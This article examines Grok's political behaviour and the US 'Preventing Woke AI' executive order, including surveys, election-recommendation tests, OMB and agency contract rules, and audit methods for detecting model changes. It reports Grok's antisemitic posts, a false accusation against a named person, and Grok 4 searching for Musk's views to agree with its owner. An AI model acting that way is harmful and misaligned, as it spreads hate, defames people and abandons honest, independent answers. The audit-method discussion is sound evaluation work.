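Opinion surveys are poorly suited to detecting hate speech. They average the answers to fixed questions posed one at a time, whereas Grok's worst posts came in particular threads. A model could consistently give moderate answers on taxes and abortion and still insult one user in a thousand because of a surname. The Times also asked its questions without the hostile threads or the restored lines.

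Graham and colleagues' results show that a survey can miss a model's extreme views. Right-leaning training produced models that volunteered extreme views about ethnic groups, but it barely changed a model's partisan score on OpinionsQA, a standard set of public opinion questions. The score moved from +0.05 to +0.01, where positive numbers lean left.

### Musk's views and the surname

Grok 4, released the day after the posts, had a different problem. It sometimes searched for Musk's opinion when users asked for its own on a controversial subject. The news agency AFP, in a report on SpaceDaily, described a tester who asked for a one-word answer on whom Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok read Musk's posts before replying. In another example, about the New York mayoral election, it wrote that a candidate's proposals "could conflict with Elon's vision". In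 AFP's own tests, Grok searched for Musk's views on some questions but not on most.

Grok 4 may have looked for Musk's views without anyone telling it to. According to xAI's explanation, which Willison reproduces, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, but it identified itself as xAI's Grok 4, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said and tried to agree. xAI responded by instructing the model to rely on "independent analysis". If this explanation is right, Grok 4 partly fits Medlock's idea of a model that matches its owner, though as a side effect of how it reasoned about its own identity.

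The same reliance on searches to learn about itself explains why Grok 4 gave "MechaHitler" as its surname. Goedecke had warned of this soon after the posts appeared. He also expected the news stories to enter later training data and strengthen Grok's association with the name. Filtering out mentions of Grok would not fully solve this, because filters would miss subtler references.

### Grok's politics in 2026

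xAI has kept selling Grok on its politics. When it released a test version of Grok 4.20 early in 2026, a spokesperson called it "the only non-woke AI in existence" and said the "woke mind virus" had lobotomised its rivals, according to Miller (2026), in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*. Musk posted screenshots in which Grok answered "No" when asked whether America is on stolen land, while ChatGPT and Claude said yes and Gemini called the matter complex. The screenshots are advertising, and they reward a short answer over an accurate one.

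xAI's published safety tests have a different focus. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses the model's behaviour under two headings, malicious use and loss of control. The more useful political measurements come from outsiders.

In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six models about contested political issues and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter then marked whether each answer gave a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* (Schorr, 2026) lists the results.

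| Model | Left only | Right only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Schorr calls Grok and Gemini the most balanced. Gemini usually gave both sides within an answer, whereas Grok took one side nearly three times out of four, but its left-wing and right-wing answers roughly cancelled out. OpenAI had told Miller in March that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed any political bias. That figure includes everyday traffic, most of which isn't about politics, so ChatGPT could still lean strongly on the questions the Post chose.

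Even Gab's model, which the far-right network says it built on "conservative principles", leaned left. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* suggests Grok probably learned from the same data as its competitors, or from their outputs. The article attributes Grok's antisemitic posts to neglected safety rules and users' prompting, which would make them a separate problem from its average political slant.

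A test of Grok in October produced very different results. The research group Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 American election races, three times each, with web search on and an instruction not to hedge. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of the answers that named a major-party candidate, and GPT chose the Democrat in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026). The two models also differed sharply in what they searched for and which sources they used.

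The percentages leave out refusals. Grok declined 375 of 1,437 times, so it recommended a Republican in about two thirds of all its responses, based on figures in a Taiwanese report, *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026). When Convovo turned search off and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. Convovo made both changes at once, so the result does not isolate the effect of search. The ordinary Grok and ChatGPT apps refused the original question altogether.

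## Whether Grok meets the "Preventing Woke AI" order

On 23 July 2025, fifteen days after Grok praised Hitler, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which limits which language models federal agencies may buy. The Star's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government encourages tech giants* (2025) describes it as the US government's first explicit attempt to shape the ideological behaviour of AI. The Pentagon had signed a contract with xAI the week before, so critics immediately asked whether Grok would meet the order's requirements.

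### What the order requires

The order does not restrict what companies sell to private customers. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), tells agency heads to buy only large language models developed in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- Truth-seeking: a model must be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". It must put accuracy and objectivity first and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or conflicting.
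- Ideological neutrality: models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in the answers, except for judgments "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

The order gives three examples of what it is meant to prevent. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people, though it did so for other races. A third answered that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. All three are progressive excesses, and none resembles what Grok had posted that month. But the order forbids dogmas "such as" DEI, so its scope is not limited to DEI and plainly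 includes Nazism.

Trump left the details to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Its guidance had to let vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt, evaluations or other documents, and to make exceptions for national security systems where appropriate. If a vendor breaks the rules and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. The order gives outsiders no right to enforce it in court.

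### The supporters' case

Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* reports that David Sacks, an investor and Trump's "AI czar", designed the order with the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan. Sacks told reporters that contracts would hold models to "a standard of truthfulness" that vendors could not sacrifice to ideological bias, and said that "really DEI is the main one". *Trump's 'anti-woke AI' order* (Bellan, 2025) reports that Sacks had accused the makers of leading AI products of building left-wing values into them and presented his position as a defence of free speech against centralised ideological control.

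Supporters of the order say the government is acting as a customer. In their view, it should hesitate to regulate private models but should not spend public money on models that give up accuracy for an agenda.

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, defended the policy before a Senate subcommittee on 10 September 2025 (official transcript, Senate Commerce Committee, *AI've Got a Plan*, 2026). Senator Eric Schmitt, a Republican, said his staff had just asked ChatGPT a series of yes-or-no questions. He said it answered that children should receive gender-affirming care, that COVID was not made in a lab and that God is not real. Kratsios replied that model makers were "beyond excited" to supply the government, and that this gave it "a lot of leverage" to push them towards accuracy.

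Schmitt's complaint was reasonable because many Americans would not want government software to state those answers as fact. But his staff had demanded one-word answers, which kept ChatGPT from admitting uncertainty, as the truth-seeking principle requires it to do.

### Applying the text to the July posts

Grok's posts fail the truth-seeking principle wherever a user had asked for facts. Its identification of "Cindy Steinberg", for instance, was apparently false. The principle does not cover the violent stories Grok wrote that day, because the users who requested them were not looking for information. One false answer also cannot disqualify a model, because every model gives some and agencies would have none to buy. The order tells OMB to allow for technical limitations.

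Neutrality is harder to judge because the rule concerns what developers "intentionally encode", and xAI has a defence for each set of instructions. It added the lines of 6 July deliberately, but it also published them, so they were arguably "readily accessible" to users. xAI says the restored lines, which it blamed for the posts and had not published, went live by accident. It could also argue that users had "prompted" the worst replies.

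These defences are weaker than they look. xAI had still written the restored lines on purpose. Users could read the published instruction to be politically incorrect, but it didn't warn them what judgments would result, such as the bot's comments on Jewish surnames.

The requirement that models be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" does not mention intent. A bot that recommends Hitler is not neutral, whatever the cause. xAI could reply that the order's word "manipulate" implies a purpose. The wording is loose enough that the official applying it could decide either way.

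xAI also has a simpler defence. The posts appeared before the order existed, and they came from the public bot on X, not from a product sold to an agency. They are evidence of how carefully xAI tests and instructs its models, but they did not breach a federal contract under the order. In the New York Times's tests, the version of Grok sold to businesses was also much more neutral.

### The charge of a double standard

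Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, told Bellan that the order was "clearly intended as viewpoint discrimination", which is when a government treats speech differently because of the opinion it expresses. The First Amendment generally forbids this. As evidence, Lemley cited the contract the government had just signed with "Grok, aka 'MechaHitler'". He said that if officials would not ban Grok for being "deliberately engineered to give politically charged answers", the order was designed to discriminate against one viewpoint.

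The contract alone doesn't prove unequal treatment, because the Pentagon signed it before the order existed. Sacks's remark about DEI is better evidence of whom the order targeted. Proving unequal treatment would require an example of the government rejecting a left-leaning model for conduct it tolerated in Grok.

Axios reported a different legal objection from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, which noted that the Supreme Court has barred the government from using its spending to control contractors' speech outside the scope of a contract. An agency can probably legally specify how its own software should answer. The objection would be stronger if a company had to change its public chatbot to keep a federal contract.

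The advocacy group Public Citizen (2025) and more than 30 other organisations wrote to OMB on 28 August asking it to bar Grok from federal use. They listed the "MechaHitler" posts, the "white genocide" replies, scepticism about the Holocaust death toll, climate denial and sexual images made without consent. They also relied on an April 2025 OMB memo that requires agencies to stop using an AI system if they cannot adequately reduce its risks. This argument does not require a definition of neutrality. The signatories added that no agency had published an evaluation of Grok.

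### What Kratsios told the senators

Two weeks later, three Democratic senators questioned Kratsios about Grok. Gary Peters asked why the administration had bought a model that produced racist and antisemitic content, and whether such content was acceptable because it was not "woke". Kratsios said the administration took truth-seeking seriously "no matter what type of bias" was involved, but he did not explain the purchase.

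Jacky Rosen asked him to commit to keeping antisemitic AI out of federal agencies, but he committed only to carrying out the order. When she pressed him, he said, "The examples that you are giving obviously aren't true seeking and accurate", and that the order was meant to help avoid such behaviour. The transcript has "true seeking", but a release from Rosen's office, *During Rosen Questioning, Trump Administration Refuses to Directly Commit*, has "truth-seeking". Rosen also said that xAI had not answered any of the questions in a bipartisan letter she had led.

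Edward Markey came closest to getting a ruling. He first asked whether a model that said it had been trained to adopt a political viewpoint would break the rules. Kratsios replied, "Yes, if the model wasn't true seeking or accurate." Markey then read out a post in which Grok wrote that "xAI tried to train me to appeal to the right", and asked whether this should disqualify xAI from federal contracts. Kratsios again began with "Yes", but then said the restrictions would apply to models that failed a standard in guidance OMB had not yet issued.

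Kratsios therefore accepted that the order was meant to prevent the conduct the senators described, but he did not find that Grok had breached it. Markey had asked about political training, which concerns neutrality, but Kratsios answered with the test for truth-seeking. The post was also weak evidence, because a chatbot can easily be wrong about its own training.

Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025), a second coalition letter sent on 29 October, overstated Kratsios's answers by calling them "an official acknowledgment" that Grok's outputs violated the order. The signatories also wrote that Kratsios had answered Markey's first question after seeing the Grok post, but the transcript shows that Markey introduced the post after that answer. They included Holocaust denial among the conduct Kratsios had condemned, though none of the exchanges they quoted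 mentions it.

### Purchases and contract rules

By the time of the second letter, Grok was available across the government. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for other agencies, announced a deal with xAI on 25 September 2025, fifteen days after the hearing. The deal let any agency use Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast until March 2027 for $0.42, and xAI promised to provide engineers to help install them. According to the coalition, it was the longest AI deal of its kind the GSA had made.

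OMB issued its guidance on 11 December, three weeks after the order's deadline. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), memo M-26-04, restated both principles but dropped the words "such as DEI". Russell Vought, the OMB director, told agencies to write the principles into new contracts and update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. They also had to give staff a way to report biased answers. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

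At a minimum, agencies must ask a vendor for an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way for users to send feedback, and a model, system or data card describing the product. An agency may also request system prompts and bias test results, but only if it decides its planned use calls for them. The basic documents would not have revealed the instructions behind Grok's July posts.

The memo is also more lenient on existing contracts. Agencies should add the new terms "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before using an option to extend a contract. Since the GSA signed the $0.42 deal before the memo, Grok could remain available under the old terms until 2027. Merve Hickok, whose Center for AI and Digital Policy signed the coalition letters, called this "a massive loophole". *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) called for OMB to review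 all existing contracts immediately and suspend any vendor that failed.

OMB's memo exempts national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. The memo covers military departments, so the Pentagon's use of Grok is exempt only where it uses the model in those systems.

The Department of Energy adopted a stricter standard on 8 May 2026. Under the contract clause in its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a system must not "systematically favor or disfavor" any party, ideology or viewpoint in its "default behavior". The clause covers the model's ordinary answers as well as the developer's intentions, so an accidental slant could break the contract, and publishing the system prompt would not excuse it.

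Even under this clause, xAI would not necessarily have lost a contract in July 2025. The company would have had time to correct the fault before the department could withhold payment, and it deleted the offending lines within days. Vendors must also give advance notice of important changes to a model's architecture, training data or safety policies, which they can't do when a change is accidental. The clause doesn't apply to national security systems or to contracts to manage and operate the department's facilities.

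The GSA took longer to settle its own clause. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that in August 2026, Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies still objected to parts of a revised draft, including its "unbiased AI principles". The agency issued the clause about a week before 6 October as a deviation from the usual procurement regulations. Some commenters on the draft were relieved but worried about how the clause would work in practice, Will (2026) reported in *'Hallelujah'*.

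### Grok's federal status in late 2026

No agency appears to have published a finding on whether Grok meets the order. The coalition was still asking for one on 2 February, in Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026). By then it was also complaining that Grok had produced sexualised images of children, and of women without their consent. It again claimed that Kratsios had confirmed violations. In March, Hickok wrote that the administration had still taken no action against xAI.

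The government has instead expanded its use of Grok. *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* (Jamison, 2026) reported on 1 September 2026 that the Pentagon had added Grok for Government to its internal AI platform. The product was accredited for sensitive but unclassified information. Hickok had already described Grok in March as available on the platform, so the September announcement may concern a new version.

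Grok may also have a role on a public federal website. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok is now powering America.gov, the U.S. government's new AI hub* (2026) makes this claim, but its only evidence is a post that Musk shared.

This record gives some support to Lemley's suspicion, since after more than a year officials have not publicly applied the order to Grok, the model that prompted his question. However, the coalition letters do not name a left-leaning model that the government has rejected under the order. Agencies may not be enforcing it against anyone, or they may have evaluated Grok privately.

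### Whether outsiders can check neutrality

If agencies don't publish their evaluations, outsiders have to test the models themselves. *Don't Change My View*, the 2025 study of ideological bias, describes a way to do this without access to a model's weights or system prompt. The auditor asks the model the same open-ended questions several times on each of two dates. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The auditor then averages the lists for each date and calculates how similar the two averages are.

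Some difference will arise by chance, because a model words its answers differently each time. To allow for this, the auditor shuffles the answers to each question between the two dates and recalculates the similarity, many times. The p-value is the fraction of shuffles that produce a similarity at least as low as the real one. The auditor reports a change if the p-value is below 0.05.

Paul Kröger and Emilio Barkett, who conducted the study, tried the method on Grok 4. They used xAI's published system prompt and a second version they wrote with a conservative Christian worldview. In 37 comparisons they switched prompts between the two sets of answers, and in 13 they kept the same one. The test classified all 50 correctly.

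But the test detects change rather than bias. A model that had been slanted since its release would never set it off, while a harmless edit might, since even spelling mistakes in a system prompt can produce a detectable difference. Running the test daily on an unchanged model would also produce about 18 false alarms a year on average at that threshold. Kröger and Barkett tried only one altered version of Grok's prompt and did not test fine-tuning. Their method might have flagged the overnight update of 7 July, but a person would still have had to read the answers to find out what was wrong.

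The Energy Department's clause calls for a more direct test, using pairs of prompts that differ only in their political side, such as requests for the best case for a Democratic policy and for a Republican one. A model that helps with one and lectures the user about the other has a measurable bias. But the vendor runs the tests, and the department receives a summary if it asks. Hickok objects to this kind of self-assessment and wants independent evaluations. She points out that xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias".

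Kratsios conceded at the hearing that the science of evaluating models was "certainly not advanced enough". He wanted the government's standards institute to work out how to measure models before anyone debated what to measure, but the order already makes vendors' contracts depend on such measurements.

Other critics doubt there is a neutral position to measure. Philip Seargeant, a linguist at the Open University, told Bellan that "language is never neutral". He asked whether a model that endorses climate science shows left-wing bias. Some people would call it objective only if it presented both sides, even if one had no scientific standing.

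On this view, a company cannot remove "woke" values from a model without putting others in their place, because the model still has to answer questions. When Grok's answer about the greatest threat to Western civilisation changed from misinformation to low fertility, for example, one political answer replaced another. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, feared that companies would rework their training data to suit the administration. She cited Musk's plan to use Grok to rewrite human knowledge and then retrain the model on the result.

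This is a strong argument against perfect neutrality, but a model can still be more or less even-handed. An agency can reasonably demand that a model give the same help to supporters of either party, and prompt pairs can test this. But prompt pairs can't show which disputed claims are true and, like opinion surveys, they would probably have missed Grok's remarks about surnames.
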